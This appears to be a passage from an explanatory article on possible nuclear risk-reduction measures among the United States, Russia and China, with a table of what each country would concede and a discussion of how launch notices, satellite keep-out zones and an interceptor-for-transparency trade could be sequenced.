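Russian officials quickly lowered expectations. On 20 November Ryabkov saw no grounds for saying formal talks would begin, with the United States or among all three countries, though he thought the summit might bring them closer. On 25 November, according to the Russian news site Life.ru, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would continue the work but no three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December, according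 to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*.

### Which measures could all three accept?

| Measure | What the United States would give up | What Russia would give up | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch notices | Little | Little | Little |
| Keep-out zones around warning satellites | A chance to attack them without warning | The same | The same |
| Mutual no-first-use promise | Part of its promise to allies | Its nuclear threat against conventional attack | Nothing new |
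| Ban on orbital interceptors | A central part of Golden Dome | Little | Little |
| Equal ceiling on launchers, with freedom to hide them | Some confidence that it could find them | Room to expand | Secrecy and room to expand |
| Cap on radar satellites | Surveillance for conventional war | Less than the others | Surveillance for conventional war |

Launch notices are the easiest place to start. China and Russia extended their launch-notice agreement in 2020 for another ten years, and a similar agreement between China and the United States would require the kind of notice that China gave voluntarily in 2024. Keep-out zones around satellites would also suit all three countries, because each relies on satellites for warning of an attack. Neither measure would make a mobile launcher or submarine harder to find.

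The other measures need a trade. In the most promising one, the United States would promise not to test or deploy orbital interceptors, and China would let others count its launchers. The United States would learn the size of China's growing force, and China would have less reason to expand it. Russia would also benefit from the American promise, so the United States could ask it to accept the same counting rules.

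The order of concessions matters because China can't take back information it has revealed, while the United States could resume work on interceptors later. The two countries could exchange smaller steps instead. China might display the launchers at one base each year for as long as the United States tested no orbital interceptors. Each country could monitor the other with its own sensors and stop cooperating if the other did. China would expose only one base at a time, and the United States could keep its ground-based defences.
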